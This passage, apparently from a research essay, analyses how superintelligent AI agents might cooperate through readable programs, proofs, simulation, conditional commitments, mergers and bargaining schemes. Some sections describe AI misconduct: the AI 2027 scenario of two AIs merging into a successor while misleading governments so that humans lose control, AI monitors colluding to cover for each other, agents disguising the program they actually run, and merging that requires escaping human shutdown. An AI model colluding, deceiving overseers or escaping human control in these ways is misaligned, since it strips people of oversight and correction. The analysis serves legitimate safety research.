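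Each power could submit a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise. If both submit this program, both hold back and get 3. If A submits anything else, B's program races and A gets at most 1, so neither power gains by switching. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. Game theorists described it as early as the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium in 2004.

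In the original game, A could switch to racing while B kept holding back. Here A can't do that, because changing A's program also changes what B's program does. The powers can therefore cooperate in a game they play only once, without a court to enforce the deal.

CliqueBot is fragile, though. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, points out that one extra space in the code is enough to break the agreement. A harmless change of wording also breaks it. If A's rule is "if the programs are the same, hold back, otherwise race" and B's is "if the programs differ, race, otherwise hold back", the rules are equivalent, but both programs race because their text differs. Powers that can talk beforehand might agree on an exact text, but that is harder if they write their programs years apart or if the programs also have to run an economy.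 Barasz and colleagues warn that a world of such programs would be close to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of other programs it accepts, but somebody would have to draw up the list in advance.

### Proving what the other program will do

A more flexible program would look at what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. Barasz and colleagues study one called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If its logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

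When two FairBots meet, they always cooperate, provided they can search through enough proofs. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems equally consistent for both to defect. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a system of arithmetic can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true. The system can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P, so each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

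The theorem looks like a trick, but its proof is short. Assume that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Then:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P is true".
2. If S is provable, the system can also prove that S is provable. Together these give P, so P is provable too.
3. By the assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
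4. But that is exactly what S amounts to, so the system has now proved S.
5. Since S is provable, P follows.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also studies a program that reverses FairBot's default, cooperating unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's, because the same argument now guarantees that each finds a proof of the other's defection. The paper also solves an open problem by showing that when this program meets a version of FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects.

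FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different systems of logic. It also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste, since FairBot could get more by defecting. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

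Real programs can't search forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers FairBots that give up once a proof exceeds a certain length. Two such FairBots both defect if the limit is too short to complete any proof. If it is long enough, a version of Löb's theorem still applies and they cooperate, but the search may take too long to run in practice. In their own study, Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do rather than running the searches, and had a computer check the results.

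Greater intelligence should help with this. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checkable mathematics behind that study in about two months, and a superintelligent agent would presumably find proofs about its rivals much faster. Some of the difficulty might remain. Suppose one program cooperates only because its search for a proof has failed. To prove that the first program will cooperate, a second program must prove that no such proof exists. That can take longer than the search did, though nobody knows how much longer in general.

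### Simulating the other program

An agent can run another program instead of proving what it will do, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response.

Suppose the small probability is 5% and two copies of this program meet. Each simulation may start another one inside it, but at every step there is a 5% chance that the program holds back without simulating, which ends the chain. The chain has 20 links on average. The program at the end holds back, the one simulating it copies that choice, and so on back to the start. Both powers therefore always hold back, although each program holds back without checking only 5% of the time. If one power submits a program that always races,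 it catches the other holding back 5% of the time and gets 1.2 on average, well below the 3 it would get if both held back. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with simulations taking the place of earlier rounds.

Simulation is simpler than proof, but it can also be slow, as *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, notes. It becomes harder with more than two agents. If each of three programs simulates both of the others, every simulation can start two more. If each simulation has a 5% chance of stopping, it starts 1.9 others on average, so the total may keep growing forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives a solution in which each program controls the random numbers that its simulations use, so that every layer is closer to stopping than the last. With this solution, the programs can reach every outcome that agreements could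 in principle support only if they all have access to the same random numbers, which would already require some cooperation among a thousand competing agents.

### What conditional commitments can achieve

These programs all make conditional commitments. A can bind itself to hold back on the condition that B has done the same. A one-sided commitment doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because if A binds itself to hold back whatever B does, B will race.

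In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved that in two-player games, conditional commitments can make any possible outcome an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee itself. This includes lotteries between several outcomes. Each player commits to its part of the deal if the other has made the matching commitment, and otherwise to whatever hurts the other most. The commitments are voluntary, since a player can also play the original game without one.

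In the robot race, each power can guarantee itself 1 by racing. Conditional commitments can therefore support the outcome in which both hold back and get 3 each. They can also support a much less equal deal, in which the powers draw lots so that both hold back a third of the time and B races alone the rest of the time. A then averages 1 and B about 4.3. The theorem doesn't determine which deal the agents will reach, so they still have the separate problem of choosing one.

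Kalai and colleagues assumed that the players know each other's strengths and goals. But as Clifton noted, an agent may be unwilling to prove its strength because the proof would expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries are close to war over territory. The second country's army may be weak or strong, and it has a weak point in one of two places. If the country lets inspectors verify the army's strength, they will also discover where the weak point is, and the first country can then make a sneak attack. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and end up at war.

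Suppose a strong country expects a payoff of 70 from war and would be offered 75 for peace if it could prove its strength. Letting inspectors in would prove it, but would also expose the country to a sneak attack that would reduce its payoff by 20. That would leave it with 55, so it prefers war. If it can instead disclose the information only to an agent that has already bound itself not to exploit it, the country can accept the 75.

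DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general result of this kind for agents that can commit to both actions and disclosures, on condition that the others make matching commitments. If an agent refuses, the others share what they know among themselves, tell it nothing and punish it. Any possible outcome can then be an equilibrium if it gives every agent at least what it could expect under that punishment. This includes the fully efficient trades that Myerson and Satterthwaite showed to be impossible when traders can lie about how much they value something. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, an agent can stay silent but can't make a false disclosure.

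So if superintelligent agents can show each other how they will act, and can prove what they know, the third premise of the argument for escape seems to hold. But DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their model as an upper limit on what advanced AIs could achieve, and they note that current systems lack these abilities. The basic version of their result also relies on commitments that, like CliqueBot, recognise only partners with exactly the expected code, though they avoid this limitation by using programs that simulate each other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that two agents may make commitments in incompatible ways.

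### Merging into one successor

Agents might avoid much of this trouble by merging. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a message to a mailing list, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but a large company has trouble getting its managers and workers to pursue its goals instead of their own.

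Two AIs could merge without that drawback. They would build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and property to it. Each would need to check the new AI only while they built it. Dai thinks this check would be much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running, and suggests that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

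Merging would deal with the hardest problem in Powell's account of war, in which a declining power attacks because its rising rival can't credibly promise to share later. If both powers hand everything to a successor that gives each an agreed share, no rising rival is left to break the promise. The agreement also doesn't depend on the threat of punishment, because the successor wants to carry it out.

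Weighting the two agents' goals can still leave one agent with nothing. Suppose the successor can build 100 structures of any kind. A wants as many robot factories as possible and B as many cathedrals, and the successor weights A's goal at 0.6 and B's at 0.4. Each factory then counts for more than a cathedral, so the successor builds 100 factories and no cathedrals. B would refuse such a merger. The two agents could instead have the successor value a 60–40 split directly, or draw lots for whose goal gets the higher weight. A and B would therefore have to bargain over shares in a merger, just as they would in a treaty.

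*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, contains a merger much like the one Dai describes. In one ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. The governments think Consensus-1 will keep the peace for the good of humanity, but it is actually designed to satisfy the goals of the two older AIs in an agreed ratio. Neither AI can cheat the other, because both fully understand how Consensus-1 works, and new tamper-evident hardware runs only Consensus-1. The merger lets the two AIs escape their dilemma, but humans lose all control.

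This is fiction and assumes that both AIs can inspect the successor perfectly, but it shows why the hardware matters as much as the code. If A hands over its weapons and B keeps its own, A won't be protected even if the successor's goals are fair. The two could transfer their weapons and factories one hundredth at a time, so that neither risks much by going first. That would be harder with something indivisible, such as the design of a decisive weapon, and an AI can't take back such a secret once it has revealed it.

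Some minds may be unable to build a joint successor but able to change themselves. Dai suggests that they could all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party to check that everyone has done so. This might not lead to a singleton, because once only two groups remain, no third party is left to check.

Human control could also prevent AIs from merging. Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it can't merge with one that doesn't, because the other AI couldn't be sure that their successor would keep the agreed goals. The thought experiment removes this obstacle by replacing the human owners with superintelligent agents, but in L Rudolf L's scenario the owners would have to give up control before their AIs could merge.

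### Whether agents can trust the code they see

The most common objection to all this is that modern AIs don't have readable source code in the relevant sense. An AI's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers, called weights, in a neural network. Developers don't write these numbers by hand and can't read the AI's plans from them. Sharing the weights would therefore give another agent detailed information about the AI, but not a clear statement of what it has committed to do.

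This objection is stronger against proof than against simulation. An agent that has a rival's weights can run them without understanding them. But it has to convincingly copy the situation in which the rival will make its real choice, and that choice might depend on years of private memories. The rival may also notice that it is in a simulation and behave better than it would in reality. And running a hostile superintelligence on one's own computers could be dangerous.

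Superintelligent agents might learn to read neural networks far better than humans can, but, as with prediction, the agents they read would also be more complicated. Instead of reading each other's whole minds, two opaque AIs might do better to write a short program that controls their robot factories and limits how fast they multiply, then check only that program. Dai's proposal has a similar advantage, since the builders of a new AI can choose a design they both understand.

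A harder problem is that the program an agent shows may not be the one it runs. Duclaux and colleagues consider agents that can always replace their programs with others that look the same to a rival but behave in any way the agent chooses. They prove that the only stable outcomes in which the agents don't randomise are then those of the ordinary game, without code-reading. If B holds back because A's program looks cooperative, A can switch to an identical-looking program that races. B still holds back, so A gains 5 instead of 3. B can make the same switch, and both end up racing.

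The theorem doesn't depend on how intelligent the agents are, but their intelligence may determine whether its assumption holds. Greater intelligence can help an inspector detect more disguises, but it can also help a cheat invent better ones. Testing has the same weakness as simulation, because a rival that can tell a test from the real situation can pass every test and still cheat later.

Agents could put the agreed program on hardware that reveals tampering, or on a shared network where nobody can change it alone. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that cryptographic systems provide some of the infrastructure for commitments but introduce security risks. The program must also control something that matters. If A has secret factories that the program doesn't control, B gains little from knowing exactly what the program will do.

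Software may be unusually hard to punish, because it can copy itself. An AI that breaks a treaty might leave a copy out of the others' reach, and an AI that agrees to merge might keep a backup that hasn't merged. Program equilibrium partly avoids this problem, since the other side's program responds when the choice is made and nobody has to catch the cheat afterwards. A hidden backup is also less dangerous if it has no chips, money or factories, because it would have to start again against a successor that has all of them. But the agents would need to know that no such resources remain hidden.

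Clifton's worries about timing and complexity also apply here. Readable programs don't help AIs that fight before they can exchange them, and inspecting a whole civilisation may use up more resources than the conflict would. An agreement that limits a few large, visible things, such as power stations, would need much less inspection than one that depends on knowing everything the other side intends.

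### Tests with readable programs and strategies

Early contests between programs that could read each other's code did not go well. In a 2013 tournament, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026). Filan recalls a later contest in which many programs searched their opponent's code for a piece of text that would mean "cooperate". Filan adds that this doesn't quite make sense, and indeed a program can include the right text and still defect.

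Language models have made more serious tests possible. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing strategy names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with random characters. Models did worse on strategies that made random choices.

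An accuracy of 88% might be enough to support cooperation. Suppose each power in the robot race judges correctly 88% of the time whether the other's program is honest, and holds back only if it judges the program honest. Two honest powers get about 2.9 each on average. A power that always races gets about 1.5, because its rival usually detects this and races too. But this assumes that a dishonest program is no harder to recognise than an honest one, and the 239 strategies in the test had not been written to fool the reader.

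Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Some copies had instructions to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Each match had ten stages. Before each new stage, each side saw the other's program from the previous stage and could rewrite its own. The researchers ran every pairing ten times in two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that cost the other player points.

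The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. They sometimes exploited the agents that avoided deception, but only moderately. In a simulated population where higher-scoring types became more common, agents that simply maximised their score took over in the Coin Game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents.

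It is hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from reading code, because each stage of the prisoner's dilemma had ten rounds and players could also reward and punish each other for earlier moves. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that, as the agents moved to simple strategies like tit-for-tat. The agents kept adapting between stages, and judges classified only about 10% of their later programs as unrelated to what the opponent had done. The study shows that models can use visible code, but it is weak evidence that visible code would lead agents who meet only once to cooperate.

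Glass's study is closer to a single meeting. Each strategy is a short document in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, sees the other's strategy and then either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all. A language model reads both documents and works out what the dictator's strategy implies. Each of the nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles. The scoring assumed diminishing returns, so 30 units were worth about 84% as much as 60.

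| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with this strategy | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those that share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

The table leaves out four conditional strategies that scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Selfish came last because every other strategy except Generous took from it after reading its document. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original 81 decisions, and two other models agreed with it on 96% and 98% of them, so the result did not depend on one judge.

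Two of the best strategies punished each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, on the grounds that unconditional sharing rewards selfish players. Chivalry protects Generous by taking from anyone who would take from it, including Cooperation coalition. Both are willing to cooperate and can read exactly what the other intends, but they disagree about how to treat a third party. In Glass's simulations of a growing population, about 80% of starting mixtures ended with Cooperation coalition among the survivors and Chivalry almost gone, and about 20% ended the other way round. Both outcomes were almost fully cooperative, so the fight did little to increase cooperation.

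The game makes trust easier than it would be in reality, because the judge carries out the same document that the other player reads, so nobody can show one strategy and use another. The judge also helps when two Mirrors meet. Each shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are equally consistent, and the judge chooses sharing because it thinks the author intended that. Superintelligent rivals might have no such judge. If half of the units were worth less than half as much as all of them, Selfish would win.

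Duclaux and colleagues studied agents that can see only part of what they need to know. They calculated how eight programs, including a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, would play against each other in a single prisoner's dilemma. With full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups: one where both sides always cooperated, one where both always defected, and one where both cooperated 11 times out of 18. Every fully cooperative equilibrium included FairBot. In simulations where programs that scored above average became more common, every population ended in full cooperation.

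The researchers then gave each program only a hint about its opponent. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the hint removed, from 0 for none to 1 for all. They also varied how cautious the programs were, meaning how sure a program had to be that its opponent deserved cooperation. The change from defection to cooperation was abrupt. When programs had to be 80% sure and the hints were about behaviour, every equilibrium was full defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

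These results depend partly on an assumption about proof lengths that mathematicians haven't proved or disproved. Under the opposite assumption, populations still cooperate at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. A more important limitation is that all the players choose from the same known list of eight programs, so a hint only has to distinguish between those eight. A real rival could write a new program designed to look like one of the trusted ones.

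Duclaux and colleagues see this kind of cooperation as a danger as well as an opportunity. Developers sometimes rely on one AI to check another, and two AIs that can read each other well enough might agree to cover for each other instead. To prevent this, developers might want to limit what AIs can learn about one another, which would also make it harder for them to escape a multipolar dilemma.

How much transparency agents need depends heavily on how cautious they are. Programs that had to be only 50% sure could cooperate at a transparency of 0.14 with hints about behaviour, or 0.07 with hints about the code. Programs that had to be certain needed complete transparency. Powers that could lose everything by trusting the wrong rival would probably want to be closer to certain.

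## Settling on one agreement when many are possible

Conditional commitments allow both powers in the robot race to hold back, but they also make many other deals possible, some very unequal. Racing also remains an equilibrium. So as agents get better at making commitments, they have more agreements to choose from, and they may not choose the same one. Economists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the problem of how agents come to play one of several possible equilibria.

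Game theorists call results like the one Kalai and colleagues proved about conditional commitments "folk theorems". Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out a general weakness in them. To agree on one of the many outcomes these theorems allow, the agents may first have to agree on what would happen without a deal. If each expects to get its own way without one, neither will see a coin toss as an improvement. An agent may also pretend to expect this to get a better offer.

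### A game of demands

Suppose two powers have 100 to divide. Each commits to a demand of 40, 50 or 60 without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what it asked for; otherwise, both get nothing.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 50 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demands 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A demands 50 | 50, 40 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| A demands 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

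Both powers demanding 50 is an equilibrium, and so is either one demanding 60 while the other demands 40. All three outcomes divide the whole 100, but A and B disagree about which is best.

In another equilibrium, each power demands 40 with a chance of 2/3 and 60 with a chance of 1/3. Against such an opponent, demanding 40 always brings 40. Demanding 60 succeeds two times in three, so it also averages 40, and demanding 50 averages only 33. Neither power can therefore gain by changing its strategy. But one time in nine both demand 60 and get nothing, and four times in nine both demand 40 and leave 20 unclaimed. Each expects 40, when both could have had 50, even though its beliefs about the other are correct and its play is optimal.

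Commitments can even create new bad equilibria. Normally the two powers wouldn't both settle for 40, because either could demand 60 instead. But suppose each commits to demand 40 if the other has made the matching commitment, and 60 if it hasn't. A power that departs from this arrangement faces a demand of 60 and can't get more than 40, so it is now an equilibrium for both to demand 40 and waste 20 every time.

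The powers can do worse still if their beliefs are mistaken. A power that is at least 5/6 sure the other will accept 40 expects at least 50 from demanding 60, and it can't get more than 50 by demanding less. If both powers believe this about each other, both demand 60 and get nothing.

Being able to read each other's programs doesn't rule this out. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, and slot 2 is worth 1 and 3. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. A stubborn program always picks its owner's favourite slot. A flexible one does the same unless it sees that the other program is stubborn, and then it gives in. Each owner has to choose a program before seeing the other's.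 Giving in from the start guarantees an owner 1, while a stubborn program gets 3 from a flexible opponent. So if the other owner will use one of these two programs, and an owner thinks the chance of the flexible one is more than a third, the best choice is a stubborn program. If both owners reason this way, nobody meets, even though the programs can read each other.

Superintelligent agents would probably split 100 evenly, as most people would. But real disputes often have no obvious midpoint. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 power stations, and B has no use for more than 50 of them. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. There are respectable arguments for both rules, and greater intelligence may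 not show that one of them is correct. If A insists on the second rule and B on the first, they demand about 117 stations in total, more than the 100 available.

Agreement gets harder as the number of agents grows. If ten agents each have an independent 90% chance of settling on the same rule, all ten will do so only 35% of the time. Agreement is more likely if it can go ahead without everyone.

### Commitment races

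In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. Similarly, a power that visibly commits to demanding 60 leaves the other a choice between 40 and nothing. *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 forum post, argues that this advantage could push agents to commit before they have thought it through. If two agents each commit to demanding 60 without knowing about the other's commitment, both get nothing.

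The post describes two AIs that think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution gives, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives. Many years later they meet, discover the difference and cannot back down from all-out war.

According to the post, even superintelligent agents might commit too early. As a group they benefit from learning more before they commit, but each one benefits from committing early, so they may make their most important commitments when they are least wise. An AI that falls for "commit now, before the others do" might also fall for many similar arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. The post's author hopes so but wouldn't count on it. Humans rarely carry out devastating threats, but they can't rewrite their own minds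 to make sure they will, and an AI might be able to.

The wiser agents still have to decide how long to think while others act. Suppose each of two powers can commit to 60 at once or spend a month thinking. If both think, they settle on 50 each. If only one thinks, the other commits first and leaves it 40. If both commit at once, they get nothing. Each power does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, so the decision about how long to think is itself a game of Chicken. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each commits at once 20% of the time, and both do so one time in 25. A power can't use what it would learn during the month to decide whether to wait, because it has to make that decision first.

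Higher stakes should make the powers more careful. If each loses 100 in a clash, they rush only one time in 15 and clash one time in 225. Their average result even improves slightly, from 48 to about 49.3. This assumes that each power correctly estimates how likely the other is to rush.

An agent can go first in a commitment race without committing earlier in time. Only commitments it knows about can influence it, so it might protect itself by refusing to look at the other side's. The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued on this basis that a superintelligence should avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now suggests only that the method might keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster. If both sides refuse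 to look, each chooses its demand without knowing the other's, as in the game above.

Agents could instead promise to withdraw a demand if it clashes with another. But DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, explains why they might not want to. If B can see that A will withdraw its demand of 60 when challenged, B has a reason to challenge it, so A may prefer a demand it can't withdraw.

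### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Clifton lists several possible remedies, including a rule from Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness. Suppose B considers an even split fair and A proposes 60–40 in its own favor. Always accepting such offers would give A a reason to be greedy, but always refusing them would leave both with nothing whenever they honestly disagree about fairness. Under Yudkowsky's rule, B accepts with a probability just under 5/6. A then expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so it gains nothing by asking for more than B considers fair. B would accept an 80–20 split with a probability just under 5/8.

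The rule greatly reduces the loss from disagreement. If A and B each believe they deserve 60, and A proposes 60–40, B accepts just under two thirds of the time. They lose about a third of the prize on average instead of all of it.

For the rule to deter A, A has to know about it before making a demand and believe that B really will turn down 40 and get nothing. If A has already bound itself to demand 60, the rule only lowers B's expected share, from 40 to about 33. The two sides also have to agree on what each offer is worth. Each agent still has to choose a standard of fairness, and an agent gains by claiming to deserve 60 if the other will accept 40. Choosing a standard therefore has much the same structure as choosing a demand, but the losses are smaller when standards conflict.

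### Making clashes less harmful

Another approach is to accept that demands will sometimes clash and reduce the damage when they do, but this can encourage bolder demands. Suppose A and B arrange to get 20 each after a clash instead of nothing. Demanding 60 is now less risky. In the equilibrium where they choose at random between 40 and 60, each now demands 60 half the time instead of a third of the time, so they clash one time in four instead of one in nine. Each still expects exactly 40, because the extra clashes cancel out the benefit of making each clash less damaging.

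A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every agent at least as well off as before, however they would have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for players who send representatives to act for them and don't know how the representatives will play. In one version, which DiGiovanni calls simulated conflict, two agents make the same demands as they otherwise would. If the demands clash, they simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting a real one. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, as long as they keep bargaining as if a real war would follow. If A and B do this in the demand game and get 20 each from a clash, each expects about 42 instead of 40.

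Sauerberg and Oesterheld try to ensure this by building a new game with the same strategic structure as the original. The players write down choices that have no effect in themselves, and commit to actions and payments that depend on what they wrote. In one version of Chicken, the new game halves every payoff and then adds 2.5, which raises the payoff for a crash from −9 to −2 and leaves the payoff for winning at 5. This rescaling doesn't change which choice is best, so the players should play as before, and neither can end up worse off. The method works because the original game has an outcome with a higher total payoff that the players would never reach on their own.

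The demand game has no such outcome. A 60–40 split already uses the whole 100, so the new game would have to leave each power's payoffs of 60 and 40 unchanged. The only rescaling of this kind that leaves two different payoffs unchanged changes nothing, so a clash would still leave both powers with zero.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outside investor for such cases. A and B promise to divide the 100 without waste, keep only what their demands would have brought them and give the rest to the investor. The investor gets all 100 if the demands clash and 20 if both demand 40. If A and B choose at random between 40 and 60 as before, the investor receives 20 on average. If the investor pays 20 in advance for this arrangement, A and B each receive 10 and expect 50 in total. They have no reason to change their demands, because they keep the payment whatever happens.

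This assumes that the investor can't influence the game and that the powers can transfer what they value. It is hard to see who could be that investor when two powers are dividing the solar system, because anyone strong enough to collect the whole prize from them would also be a great power. But groups in separate disputes could exchange their surpluses.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods, but not the outside investor, on random two-player games with three to nine options per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing between them harder, since the players could now argue about who should pay whom.

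### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal protects what an agent values by giving others something harmless to threaten. Tobias Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, compares it to a honeypot. In Clifton's example, an AI might treat a threat to simulate clouds exactly as it treats a threat against its owner's real interests. Someone who wants a concession is then just as likely to get it by threatening to simulate clouds. If the AI refuses and the other side carries out its threat, it simulates some clouds instead of ruining a city.

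The other side will make the harmless threat only if it believes the AI would give in to it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) stresses this need for credibility, but argues that surrogate goals have two advantages over a commitment never to give in to threats: they don't harm the other player, and they don't require anyone to work out who has the stronger bargaining position.

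Surrogate goals can still harm the agent that adopts them. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows that the agent's bargaining position worsens if the other side would rather carry out the harmless threat than the original one. Such a threat is more believable, so the agent may have to concede more. But if the harmless threat is less attractive than the original, the other side will ignore it. The agent therefore has to balance these two risks, but Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually lack perfect knowledge of how attractive each threat is.

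### Successive rounds and the incentive to take part

Agents could also make commitments that allow for another attempt. Clifton suggests a hierarchy in which agents whose first commitments are incompatible try to resolve the conflict through a second bargaining process, then a third if necessary. Suppose the second round of the demand game is worth 40 to each power. A power that demands 60 in the first round then gets 60 if the other demands 40, and gets 40 otherwise, so demanding 40 is never better. This might help, because if neither power demands 40, demanding 60 is never better than demanding 50. But two powers that expect each other to demand 60 lose nothing by demanding 60 themselves, and they reach the last round with the original problem unsolved.

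DiGiovanni and colleagues studied whether agents would have their own reasons to adopt a fallback. Each program makes its usual demand, then checks whether the result is wasteful and whether the other program will also renegotiate. To avoid a new dispute over which fallback to use, each program offers a set of outcomes, and the two choose an efficient one that both sets contain. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each agent expects to do at least as well if it offers enough outcomes to guarantee each side the least it would get from any efficient deal.

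In the demand game, this fallback guarantees each side 40 after a clash instead of nothing. An agent can safely offer it because the other side could have got 40 anyway by giving in completely, so the offer doesn't reward stubbornness. But the fallback doesn't guarantee more than 40. If it leads both sides to demand 60 every time, they clash and get 40 each, which is no more than they expected from choosing at random in the original game.

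The proof assumes that agents commit simultaneously, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs, and believe that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't need simultaneous commitments, but also says that the main algorithm needs repair because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The likely solution is to offer the fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder because of it.

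It isn't obvious how to test for that. Suppose an agent demands 60 from everyone, including those who refuse to use a fallback, so it doesn't treat participants worse than anyone else. But it might have demanded only 50 if it had known there would be no fallback. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether other agents should accept this.

Checking intentions in such detail may also be impractical. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards, but finding out whether such an improvement exists is sometimes computationally hard.

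### Leaving the problem to AIs

If superintelligent agents are much better than humans at bargaining, it may seem sensible for humans to build obedient AIs and let them choose an agreement. DiGiovanni expects that AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement. The main worry is that humans or early AIs will make commitments that rule these improvements out.

For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval, to keep it from drifting away from what people want. But if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human. Timing could matter too, since surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments.

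In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges is more pessimistic about delegation, arguing that making AIs do what their owners want is not enough to prevent catastrophic bargaining failures, and that people can't safely leave the solution to the AIs. Obedience can even cause the failure. If two owners each order their AI never to accept less than 60, and both AIs obey, neither owner gets anything. Torges thinks developers are better placed to coordinate than their more far-sighted successors, either by building separate but compatible systems or by building one system together. Developers may also find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour.

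It is also unclear whether AIs will become good at bargaining as quickly as at other things. In April 2026 DiGiovanni found that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material, although they could help with some tasks. Models have improved since then, but a model can be excellent at mathematics and still recommend a commitment that it would later judge to be a mistake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes a first set of tests for this kind of mistake and says that very limited capacity is holding back the work.

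Humans can delegate the problem before they have solved all of it, by leaving their AIs free to renegotiate instead of giving them fixed demands. But a developer who waits for wiser AIs to choose a bargaining strategy risks letting a rival commit first, as does a power that spends a month thinking. And if superintelligent agents took over from the humans, as in the thought experiment, they might inherit commitments made by less capable predecessors.

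## Whether an agreement would survive growth, newcomers and selection

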